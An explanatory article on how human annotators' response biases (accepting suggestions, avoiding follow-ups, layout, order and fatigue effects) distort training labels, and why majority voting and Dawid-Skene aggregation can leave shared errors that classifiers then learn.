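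In the abstract of the *Harvard Data Science Review* version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) emphasize the wrong suggestions that people accepted. The accuracy figures suggest a milder reading. In signal detection terms, the extra typing seems to have changed the participants' criterion, so that they needed more evidence before rejecting a suggestion, without making them worse at telling right values from wrong ones.

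Whether such a shift does harm depends on the mix of items, as it did with the invented annotators Ana and Ben. If most suggestions are right, the needless rejections it prevents can outnumber the extra errors it lets through. If most are wrong, the reverse is more likely.

The two mistakes also have different consequences for training data. A wrong suggestion that a reviewer accepts enters the dataset unchanged, and models tend to repeat their mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors left over from pre-annotation were more systematic than those people made when labeling unaided. They propose having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a suggestion creates no extra work for the reviewer.

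Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. A week before the task, 1,230 participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favorably missed more planted errors and were less accurate overall, while skeptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. Participants who did not take the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favorably. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain part of the result, although it held after they controlled for demographics and time spent.

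The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was small, and participants may have thought they had little chance of winning it. Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong also made no difference, so people apparently did not form a lasting first impression of the supposed AI.

The type of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of values that appeared in the right place but broke one of the task's definitions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion for a table from the company BlackBerry. Seeing why it was correct required knowledge of two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

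People seem to have checked whether the BlackBerry value matched the table, and to have had much more trouble applying the rules. If the main problem had been a general tendency to say yes, most of them would have accepted that value.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the accepted errors people would have made unaided. A hiring study did make that comparison. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose candidates unaided, but followed severely biased AI recommendations about 90% of the time. Hiring is a matter of judgment, however, and people may accept suggestions more readily there than when they can check a number against a table.

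### Avoiding follow-up questions

Surveys often use filter questions to decide which further questions to ask. Someone who says they have bought pants in the last three months may then have to report what the pants cost, whether the price included tax and whether they bought them online. After a few rounds, respondents can learn that answering no is quicker.

Respondents can find it harder to learn that a yes leads to more questions when a survey groups its filter questions, so that they answer all of them before seeing any follow-ups. In most early experiments, this grouped format drew more yes answers than the interleafed format, where each filter question is followed immediately by its own follow-ups. This may be because respondents falsely say no in the interleafed format to save work, or because they falsely say yes in the grouped format out of acquiescence.

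Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys*, linked answers from a telephone survey to administrative records, which let them distinguish avoidance from acquiescence. False noes in the interleafed format would point to avoidance, and false yeses in the grouped format to acquiescence. They found strong support for avoidance and less for acquiescence, and concluded that the grouped format gave more accurate answers. But they also found that respondents did not always underreport.

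An earlier experiment was less favorable to grouping. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), in *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, found that the difference between formats grew with the number of filter questions and was larger when the follow-ups were harder, as one would expect if people were avoiding work. But where the researchers could check the answers, the grouped format was no more accurate, and it left more follow-up questions unanswered. The details of a purchase may be harder to recall when respondents return to it after several other topics.

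Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* summarizes a decade of later survey research, which has confirmed the habit of avoiding follow-up questions in some settings but not in others. One study estimated that respondents underreported household purchases by about 5 percentage points in the first wave of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which feeds into the official measure of inflation. But more than 10,000 people who completed four waves of the same survey tended to give better answers over time, whereas their answers should have worsened if they kept learning how to avoid questions. Smartphone users, for whom extra questions are more of a burden, also did not trigger fewer follow-up questions, though they answered them less well.

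Labeling tasks can create the same incentive. In *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), annotators who marked a comment "hateful" had to make two further annotations, one of them about whether it contained a call to action, while those who marked it "not hateful" had no more to do. If annotators in such a task avoid work, the dataset will contain too few comments labeled hateful. This is a bigger problem when hateful comments are already rare.

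In *Motivated misreporting in crowdsourcing*, Hsieh, Sanders and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers avoid follow-up questions. They recruited people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and a commercial survey panel, and assigned each person to answer a survey, code tweets or code images, with either grouped or interleafed questions. In the survey, the two formats produced nearly the same number of noes, with no statistically significant difference. Of six filter questions about clothing, for instance, respondents answered no to an average of 2.2 in the grouped format and 2.5 in the interleafed one.

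Later conference slides by Hsieh, Eckman and colleagues, *Data Quality Concerns in Scientific Tasks*, do report a format effect in the survey, but only among the Mechanical Turk workers. For the image task, participants looked at 40 photographs of buildings in Haiti after the earthquake and said whether they could see a beam, a column, a slab and a wall, and whether each was damaged. They reported an average of 87 visible elements out of a possible 160 in the interleafed format and 69 in the grouped one, the reverse of what avoidance should have produced.

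Perhaps asking about damage right after asking about a beam made people look at each part of the building more carefully. The results are preliminary, according to the slides, and only 282 of 714 participants completed the image task, so the kinds of people who finished may have differed between the two formats. The slides include no results for the tweets.

The clearest sign of this habit in labeling therefore comes from the emissions experiment. People were less willing to reject a suggested value when they then had to type the right one, which was in effect a follow-up question. Developers have reason to expect some avoidance when one label creates more work than another, but the evidence is too mixed to predict how much.

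### Five layouts for the same tweets

Layout can also change labels when no answer leads to extra questions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, 917 Prolific workers labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, all using the same definitions. Hate speech was language that expressed hatred of a group or was intended to demean its members. Offensive language was highly offensive but did not meet that definition, and a tweet could contain both.

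The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet for each layout. They then fine-tuned a separate BERT model, a language model widely used for classifying text, on each layout's labels. The table shows the share of positive labels and the balanced accuracy of the resulting models, which is the average of their accuracy on positive and negative cases.

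| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
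| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The single-screen layout, which the researchers suspect is the most common in practice, produced the fewest labels of each kind. Annotators could tick both boxes, but some may have ticked one and moved on. Seeing the two categories together may also have made them focus on the difference between hateful and offensive. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers regretted not including a version with the boxes in reverse order.

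An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, published in 2022, provides a partial check on these results. In both experiments, when the questions about each tweet were split over two screens, annotators found more hate speech if the hate speech question came first. The rates were 46.6% against 39.3% in 2022 and 29.6% against 28.2% in 2023. But splitting the questions lowered the rate of offensive labels in 2022, from 40.0% to about 35%, and raised it in 2023, from 51.6% to almost 59%. So asking about hate speech first had an effect in the same direction both times, though a much smaller one in 2023, and nobody can yet predict how splitting the questions will affect offensive labels.

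The models trained on the five sets of labels also differed. On the same test tweets, with labels pooled from every layout, their accuracy varied by 3 percentage points for offensive language and by 2.3 for hate speech. The model trained on single-screen labels was the worst at recognizing offensive language. The researchers also tested the models against single-screen labels alone. Scores for offensive language were then below average, while scores for hate speech were the highest of any layout. A developer could therefore judge the same model differently depending on the layout used to collect the test labels.

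The researchers found that models had no advantage on test labels from the layout they were trained on, though they might be expected to learn that layout's peculiarities. Some layouts may simply have produced less consistent labels than others.

The differences in label rates are better supported than the differences between models. The tests on label rates accounted for each annotator supplying many labels. The accuracy figures are averages over ten training runs, which reduces the effect of chance in training, but every run for a layout used labels from the same 180 or so people. A different group working with the same layout might have produced a somewhat better or worse model.

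Without agreed right answers, nobody can say which of the five layouts produced the most accurate labels. The researchers recommend collecting labels with several layouts, particularly for test sets, so that the result does not depend on a single layout.

### The influence of the previous item

After a vicious comment, a merely rude one can seem mild. Survey researchers call this contrast, and they call the opposite effect, in which a judgment moves toward the previous one, assimilation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for both in existing datasets. Their basic model predicts a worker's answer to item t from the same worker's answer to the item before it:

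Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂Gold + noise

Gold is the expert answer for the current item. If workers respond only to that item, β₁ should be zero. A negative β₁ means they tend to move away from their last answer, and a positive β₁ means they tend to stay close to it. For yes-or-no tasks, the researchers used the logistic version of the model and controlled for how often each worker answered yes overall.

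In one such task, workers read about two events and judged which had happened first. Among those who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.57, so an item with a 50% chance of a yes after a no would have about a 36% chance after a yes. In another task, which asked whether one sentence followed from another, β₁ was −0.17, which would lower the chance from 50% to about 46%.

Either contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a no is due after a yes, could produce this pattern. The fallacy seems more likely when annotators judge the order of events, since it is hard to see how one pair of events could make the next pair look different. Either way, the bias breaks up runs of identical answers, including runs that are correct.

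Ratings of translations showed assimilation instead, meaning that a good translation raised the score of the next one. Workers scored 100 translated sentences in a row on a 100-point slider. The effect (β₁) was only 0.03 for reliable workers but 0.19 for workers whose ratings had failed quality checks. In ratings of the emotions in news headlines, the researchers found no significant effect once they left out the workers who agreed least with the experts.

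Even a small effect can remain after averaging if everyone sees the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues compared translations that followed a poor one with translations that followed a good one. The scores differed by 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per translation, and still by 0.12 with the average of 15 workers, because all 15 had just seen the same previous sentence. Comparisons between whole translation systems are less affected, since each system's sentences follow good and bad ones about equally often, but this balance doesn't help a model trained on the scores of individual sentences.

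Giving each worker a separate random order turns this shared bias into noise, which can be reduced by averaging several labels for the same item. Randomizing does less for a dataset with one label per item, because each label remains affected by whatever came before it. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) still recommend it in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*.

### Fatigue and straightlining

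Labels can also change gradually over a session. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), summarizes a 2024 study by Beck and four colleagues in which annotators became less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. The change was statistically significant but small.

The layout experiment shows a similar pattern. Two of its groups labeled all their tweets for either offensive language or hate speech, then went through the same tweets again for the other. Annotators labeled 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. The researchers suspected fatigue but had not yet tested for it.

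Fatigue is only one possible cause. An annotator who has read forty hateful tweets may have become used to them, or may have learned to apply the definition more strictly. Either change would raise the annotator's criterion for labelling a tweet hateful. Fatigue might also reduce sensitivity, but distinguishing these explanations requires known answers, which are rarely available for hate speech.

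Practice can also improve labels during a session. Among the reliable translation raters, the previous sentence influenced ratings most in the first third of the batch (β₁ = 0.044) and least in the last third (0.015), perhaps because the raters had settled on how to use the scale by then. The rejected workers showed no such improvement.

An annotator's labeling can change more between sessions than within them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock phrasing in research papers, two annotators saw examples in random order and marked which ones they found annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was steady after the first fifth of the task. The other's was steady within each of two batches but rose between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% on one group of papers.

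That annotator worked on the batches on different days, and the researchers analyzed the first batch before the second began, so a change of mood or knowledge of the early results could each explain the jump. Both annotators gave most repeated examples the same label again, 61 of 80 for one and 67 of 80 for the other. Two people are too few to establish what usually happens, but a check for gradual decline would have missed this jump.

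Tiredness fits well under situational noise in Chew and colleagues' framework when it causes scattered mistakes. If tiredness makes most annotators answer "no" more often, the errors will also be systematic, and items that always appear late in the session will get too few positive labels.

At the extreme, an annotator stops judging the items and gives the same answer to one after another. Survey researchers call this straightlining. It inflates the count of whichever label the annotator chose, which may be the first on the list or the one that requires no further work. Mathur and colleagues found workers who gave every item in a batch the same label. Such workers can hide other biases. When the researchers removed them, the influence of the previous item became clearer.

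Straightlining seems to have been uncommon in the emissions experiment. Beck and colleagues point out that accuracy varied greatly from table to table, which would not happen if most people had been answering without looking. Participants also caught 82% of the spelling errors, and anyone who accepted every suggestion would have missed them all, so at most about 18% can have done so. However, Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the task, which had only ten tables, may have been too short to reveal the effects of fatigue.

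In longer tasks, a run of identical labels is not enough to identify a straightliner. If 95% of comments are harmless, a careful annotator has about a 36% chance of correctly marking 20 in a row as harmless. If only half are harmless, the chance is about one in a million.

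## Why majority voting often leaves the bias in place

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to have several annotators label each item and keep the majority answer. This works well if the annotators' mistakes are independent, so that one person's mistake on an item doesn't make someone else more likely to make the same one. Each annotator must also be right more often than wrong on every item, not just on average. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) cites a 2016 theorem showing that, under conditions of this kind, the error rate of a majority vote falls exponentially as the number of annotators grows.

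Response bias can break both conditions. Annotators who fall back on the same default answer tend to make the same mistakes, and on some items all of them may be wrong.

### Three annotators and 1,000 items

The annotator in the earlier example labels 500 A items and 500 B items and doesn't know the answer for 20% of each class. Working alone, this annotator produces 100 wrong labels, whether by guessing evenly or by choosing B whenever unsure. Now suppose three such annotators label every item.

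Suppose first that they are ignorant of different items, meaning that whether one of them knows an answer has no bearing on whether the others do. If all three guess evenly when unsure, each has a 10% chance of being wrong on any item. The vote goes wrong when two or three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

Voting therefore cuts the errors from 100 to 28, or 2.8%.

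If all three default to B instead, they never mislabel a B item. On an A item, each has a 20% chance of not knowing and answering B, so the chance of a wrong vote is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

This applies only to the 500 A items, so 52 labels are wrong, or 5.2% of the dataset. All 52 are A items labeled B. More annotators would still help, because each is right 80% of the time on any A item. Five annotators would reduce the dataset's error rate to 2.9%.

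Now suppose that all three annotators don't know the correct labels for the same 200 items, perhaps because those comments are sarcastic. If they guess evenly, each majority vote is like the majority of three coin tosses and is wrong half the time. That leaves 100 wrong labels, as many as one annotator would have produced. If they default to B, all three label the 100 unknown A items B. The error rate is again 10%, but every wrong label is now unanimous, and adding a hundred annotators with the same gap and the same default would not change any of them.

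Real annotators fall somewhere between these extremes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a large group. If any two votes have correlation γ, then n votes vary as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent votes would. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand annotators are worth about ten. But whether a very large vote ends up right depends on how strong the shared influence is on each item. If most annotators still get the item right, enough votes will produce the correct label. If most get it wrong, extra votes only make the wrong label look more secure. Language models can share mistakes too: in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

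### Agreement can rise along with the errors

Developers often judge labels by how well the annotators agree. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

(A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, and C is the share we would expect to match if they picked labels at random, using each label at its usual rate. Kappa calculates C from each annotator's own rates, while alpha uses rates pooled across all annotators. Neither formula compares the annotators' labels with the correct ones.

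The table shows kappa for the four versions of the example and what happens if the developer keeps only the items on which all three annotators agree. Alpha would be practically the same as kappa, since the annotators use each label equally often.

| | Wrong labels after voting | Kappa | Unanimous items | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant of different items, guess evenly | 28 | 0.64 | 730 | 1 |
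| Ignorant of different items, default to B | 52 | 0.67 | 760 | 4 |
| Ignorant of the same items, guess evenly | 100 | 0.80 | 850 | 25 |
| Ignorant of the same items, default to B | 100 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 100 |

In the first row, two annotators are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so A is 0.82. Each uses both labels equally often, so C is 0.5 and kappa is 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. In the last row, they agree on everything. Every annotator in the table is 90% accurate, yet the dataset with the highest kappa has more than three times as many errors as the dataset with the lowest.

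Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe how annotators' agreement overstates their accuracy when they lean in the same direction. Two people who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would have perfect agreement. A low kappa also doesn't prove that labels are bad. If 95% of the items were A, two independent annotators with 90% accuracy on both classes would have a kappa of only about 0.25, because they would often agree by chance.

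Instructions can create a shared bias as easily as laziness can. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project that measures student engagement by counting raised hands. Its annotators may agree almost perfectly, since raised hands are easy to see, but their labels will miss every student who is engaged but quiet.

Some developers discard items on which annotators disagree. This works very well when mistakes are independent, leaving one wrong label among 730 in the first row of the table. In the last row, it removes nothing. A real dataset is likely to contain both kinds of item, and the filter can then do harm by discarding difficult items that careful people read differently and keeping those on which everyone took the same shortcut.

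*WordNet-feelings* (2018), which sorted the meanings of English words into types of feeling, took a more cautious approach. Two annotators labeled each meaning, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They also relabeled every meaning that both annotators had marked "not a feeling", because agreement by chance was especially likely in that category. Relabeling can catch chance agreement, but probably not a habit that the new annotators also have.

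### Estimating each annotator's errors

In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) note that giving every annotator's vote equal weight amounts to assuming that all annotators are equally reliable. The best-known alternative comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often individual observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. One of their datasets contained five anesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery.

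The method describes each annotator by a table of error rates, with a row for each true class and a column for each label. The table for Ana, the invented annotator who says yes easily, would show that she marks 90% of real attacks and 40% of harmless comments as attacks. With known answers, anyone could fill in such a table by counting. Without them, the method estimates the tables and the true labels in turn:

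1. Start with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote.
2. Treat these as true, and count how common each class is and how often each annotator gives each label to items of that class.
3. Use the resulting tables to calculate, for every item, the probability of each class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

For three annotators who gave the labels y₁, y₂ and y₃, the calculation in step 3 is

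P(true class is k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × θ₃(k, y₃)

where π(k) is the share of items in class k and θ₁(k, y₁) is how often the first annotator gives the label y₁ to items of that class. The sign ∝ means that the results still need dividing by their total so that they add up to 1. Multiplying the three rates is correct only if the annotators' mistakes are independent among items of the same true class.

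Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which the majority loses. Class 1 contains 20% of the items and class 2 the other 80%. Two annotators label an item 1, and a third labels it 2. The first annotator gives the label 1 to 75% of class 1 items but also to 40% of class 2 items, and for the second annotator the rates are 65% and 30%. The third gives the label 2 to only 10% of class 1 items and to 80% of class 2 items. The two products are

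class 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

class 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

so class 2 has a probability of 89%. It benefits from being the more common class, but it would still have a probability of 66% if the classes were equally common, because the third annotator is so much more reliable.

The Dawid-Skene method deals well with individual biases. An annotator who answers without looking gives each label at the same rate whatever the true class, so their answers cancel out of the calculation. An annotator who leans one way still contributes information. When Ben, who is reluctant to say yes, marks a comment as an attack, his answer multiplies the odds that it is one by 6 (60% / 10%), whereas a yes from Ana multiplies them by only 2.25 (90% / 40%). For a no, Ana's answer is the stronger evidence. A single reliability score for each annotator couldn't capture this difference.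 *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene over voting when annotators have different patterns of error.

The method can even correct a default that all the annotators share, as long as they use it on different items. In the second row of the table, no annotator ever labels a B item A, so any item with at least one A answer must be A. Of the 52 items that majority voting got wrong, 48 had a two-to-one split. With accurate error tables, the method corrects all 48 and leaves only the 4 unanimous mistakes, which lowers the error rate from 5.2% to 0.4%.

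### Errors that Dawid-Skene cannot see

The Dawid-Skene method fails when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose there are 500 items of each class, and all three annotators default to B on the same 100 A items. The dataset then contains 400 items unanimously labeled A and 600 unanimously labeled B. The best-fitting model has 400 A items, 600 B items and three annotators who never make a mistake. It can't represent the 100 shared errors because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent.

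Shared ignorance also misleads the method when the annotators guess evenly. They are then unanimous on 85% of the items. If they all have the same error rate e, the method looks for the rate that would produce this much unanimity by independent mistakes:

(1 − e)³ + e³ = 0.85

The solution is about 5.3%, roughly half the true error rate of 10%. The method would also give every two-to-one majority a 95% chance of being right, although these majorities are right only half the time.

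The same problem can arise with expert annotators. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, analyzed chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had independently checked the X-rays for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Judged against the majority, each radiologist missed between 14% and 25% of the cases. The estimates from a Dawid-Skene type model were higher, between 24% and 36%, because the majority had probably missed some cases too.

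The second reader had the highest error rates in both analyses. Walter and Irwig suggest that this reader may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but they also note that the first and third readers may have made the same mistakes. Two readers who share errors confirm each other's answers, so both look more accurate than they are, and a more independent reader can look less accurate.

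Labels from three annotators can't distinguish between these explanations. With two classes, the model has seven unknowns: how common the first class is, and two error rates for each annotator. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of these combinations must add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. That is just enough to estimate the unknowns, but not enough to also test the assumption of independence. With a fourth annotator, there are nine unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, so the assumption can be tested.

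Statistical checks for shared errors are not very dependable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four medical tests, which correspond to annotators here. The first two tests shared errors on patients who had the disease. A standard check, which compares the observed correlation of each pair with the correlation the model predicts, flagged the right pair only 12% of the time. In 65% of cases it flagged the third and fourth tests, whose errors were independent. The check found a problem in 74% of the fitted models, so it has some use as a general warning, but it would usually misidentify which annotators share errors.

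Statisticians can also allow for shared errors in the model. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) reports a later simulation in which this improved the estimates substantially when the researchers specified which tests were dependent. When the model had to estimate the dependencies itself, it did reasonably well in simple cases but had trouble converging in complex ones. A developer may know that two annotators trained together, but will rarely know in advance which shortcut a whole workforce is taking. If everyone takes the same shortcut on the same items, only outside evidence, such as items with known answers, can reveal it.

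The probabilities that these methods attach to labels need similar caution. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with actual accuracy in 39 datasets labeled by people. On average, the winning label's share of the votes understated its chance of being right, while Dawid-Skene overstated it. Independent errors can explain the understatement. In the first row of the table, for example, a two-to-one majority has only 67% of the votes but is right 90% of the time.

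Dawid-Skene's overconfidence is more worrying. Singer and colleagues prove that an ideal calculation of this kind gives accurate probabilities when its assumptions hold and its error rates are correct, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. Plausible causes include shared errors and error tables estimated from too few labels. Averaging the two methods' probabilities and rescaling the result against known answers lowered the mean calibration error from majority voting's 12.0 percentage points to 8.5. That is a useful gain, but it again depends on having some correct labels.

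### When the minority is right, or there is no right answer

These calculations assume that every item has one correct label. Many researchers reject that assumption for questions such as whether a joke is offensive. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation published at seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It argues that majority voting silences minorities, that projects can improve their agreement statistics by removing dissenters, and that models such as Dawid-Skene wrongly treat people as "noisy sensors" of a single truth.

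The arithmetic of voting supports part of this complaint. Suppose that a fifth of annotators belong to a community that recognizes a coded insult, and that all of them, and nobody else, mark it as an attack. With three randomly chosen annotators, the comment has a 10.4% chance of being labeled an attack, by the same calculation as for the A items earlier. With fifteen, the chance falls to about 0.4%. Adding annotators makes the label worse because the majority lacks the relevant knowledge. Dawid-Skene would probably make it worse still, by treating the community's answers as false alarms and giving less weight to their future attack labels.

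How often this happens in practice is less clear. Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the makeup of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that combined labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. In studies that Beck reviewed, Black annotators disagreed with the majority more often in a toxicity task, but race made no significant difference in a hate speech task.

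These results show that voting can favor one group's judgments and that the effect depends on the task. They don't establish the review's broader claim that consensus typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. The review groups papers by theme but doesn't measure how often voting changes a label, and the seven conferences it covers publish mainly in English.

Munir and colleagues want developers to preserve the range of answers, for example by storing a distribution of labels for each item or by having annotators discuss their reasons. The discussion has to let annotators keep disagreeing. Thomas and colleagues criticize projects in which annotators talk until their agreement score (kappa) passes a threshold, because this can erase real ambiguity and make a shared bias look like an agreed definition.

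Preserving every answer also keeps those of yes-sayers and straightliners along with those of dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues, who favor preserving disagreement, acknowledge that it is difficult to separate from spam and inattention. They point to control items whose answers no reasonable person would dispute. An annotator who gets those right but disagrees with everyone else on a contested comment probably has a view worth keeping.

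Munir and colleagues note that workers who fear they won't be paid give the answer they think the customer wants, so some dissent never reaches the dataset. Storing individual labels will not recover the opinions these workers withheld.

For a question with a factual answer, such as whether an X-ray shows disease, a single label is the right goal, and shared errors are the main danger. When the question is about values, the developer must first decide whose judgment the label should represent. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical check of whether a set of labels looks more like one truth measured with error or several personal truths. Like any analysis of disagreement, it helps little against a bias that all the annotators share.

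## What a model learns from biased labels

Developers train a model to match the labels that remain after voting, including the wrong ones. The harm from wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their number.

### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the correct ones. Researchers classify it by what affects an item's chance of getting a wrong label.

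| Kind of noise | Chance of a wrong label | A way of answering that causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | The same for every item | Guessing evenly when unsure, and being unsure equally often about every item |
| Class-dependent | Different for A items and B items | Defaulting to B when unsure, and being unsure equally often about every item |
| Item-dependent | Different from one item to the next | Any guessing habit, if some items leave the annotator unsure more often than others |

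Symmetric noise is also called random classification noise, the term Diochnos (2026) uses in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) traces class-dependent noise to confusion between similar classes, as in crowdsourced image labeling. Its example of item-dependent noise is medical diagnosis from images, where some scans are harder to read than others.

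Human labels mostly seem to belong in the last row. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for CIFAR, a pair of widely used photograph collections, and used statistical tests to show that the errors depended on the image's features as well as its class.

### How a default moves the cutoff

Consider a classifier that has to tell harmless comments (A) from attacks (B). It sees only the text, so among comments that look alike to it, some may be attacks and others not. Let p be the share of attacks among them, which is the true probability of B. Annotators mislabel A items as B at rate a, and B items as A at rate b. The B labels then consist of A items with a wrong label, a(1 − p), and B items with the right one, (1 − b)p. Together these make

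a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = a + (1 − a − b)p

A flexible enough model with enough data will learn this quantity instead of p. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the same formula for rates that vary from item to item. They assume that a + b is below 1, since otherwise the labels would be unrelated to the truth or negatively correlated with it.

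A classifier normally answers B when the learned probability is above 0.5, which happens when p is above

(0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

The table applies this to an annotator who doesn't know the answer for 20% of the items in each class.

| | a | b | Learned probability of B | Model answers B when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0 | 0 | p | 0.5 |
| Guesses evenly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8p | 0.5 |
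| Always B when unsure | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 + 0.8p | 0.375 |
| Always A when unsure | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8p | 0.625 |

If the two classes are equally common, each of the three habits makes 10% of the labels wrong. But even guessing leaves the cutoff unchanged, while defaulting to B lowers it to 0.375. For a comment with a 40% chance of being an attack, a model trained on the even guesser's labels learns a probability of 42%, and a model trained on the labels of the annotator who defaults to B learns 52%, so only the second model calls the comment an attack. The second model has in effect learned a lower criterion and behaves as if missing an attack were 1.67 times as bad as a false accusation (0.625 / 0.375), although nobody chose that policy.

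This kind of default does limited damage, because it changes the answer only for items with p between 0.375 and 0.5. Where the text settles the question, p is 0 or 1, the model learns 0.2 or 1, and its answer is still correct. The learned probability still rises with p, so the model ranks comments in the right order. A developer who knew a and b could restore the correct decisions by raising the model's cutoff to 0.6, but finding a and b usually requires some items with known answers.

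Guessing evenly is harmless only when the cutoff is 0.5. Suppose a website wants to remove a comment only if it is more than 90% likely to be an attack. A model trained on the even guesser's labels never learns a probability above 0.9, even for the most blatant attack, so the website would remove nothing. Menon and colleagues prove more generally that at any cutoff other than 0.5, the developer needs to know the error rate to make the right decisions.

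### When ignorance depends on the item

So far the annotator has been equally likely to be unsure about every item. Now let the probability of not knowing, u(x), vary. An annotator who defaults to B mislabels A items at the rate u(x) and never mislabels B items, so the model learns

u(x) + [1 − u(x)]p

The learned probability of B can't be lower than u(x), so if u(x) is above one half, the model always answers B, even for items that are certainly A. At u(x) = 0.4, the model answers B whenever the true probability of B is above 0.17.

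When an unsure annotator guesses evenly between the two labels, both error rates equal u(x)/2, and the cutoff stays at 0.5 for any u(x) below 1. Menon and colleagues prove that a model with the best possible accuracy on noisy labels also has the best possible accuracy on the correct ones, if each item's two error rates are equal and below one half. The guarantee gets weaker as guessing increases. If the annotator doesn't know the answer for 90% of some group of items, a model that falls 1 percentage point short of the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels could fall up to 10 points short on the correct ones. More data can close that gap, but it can't correct for an annotator who defaults to one label when unsure, because defaulting makes the two error rates unequal.

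The effect of biased labels depends on how an annotator's ignorance is distributed across the comments. Suppose 1,000 comments are split evenly between A and B, and a competent reader could classify all of them from the text. An annotator who defaults to B when unsure mislabels 100 of the A comments.

If those 100 are scattered evenly, the model learns that the probability of a B label is 0.2 for A comments and 1 for B comments, and it classifies every comment correctly. But suppose the annotator understands 750 comments perfectly and is unsure about 80% of the other 250, which are sarcastic. Half of the sarcastic comments are A, and 100 of those 125 get the label B. The model now learns a probability of at least 0.8 for every sarcastic comment and predicts B for all of them. It therefore misclassifies all 125 sarcastic A comments, including the 25 that the annotator labeled correctly, and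 so makes more mistakes than the labels contained.

Voting would make this worse. With three such annotators, unsure independently of one another, the majority would mislabel about 112 of the 125.

The example assumes that the model can recognize sarcasm, or at least the words that go with it. A model that recognized neither would spread the errors over other comments and do less harm. Better models may therefore reproduce this kind of bias more faithfully.

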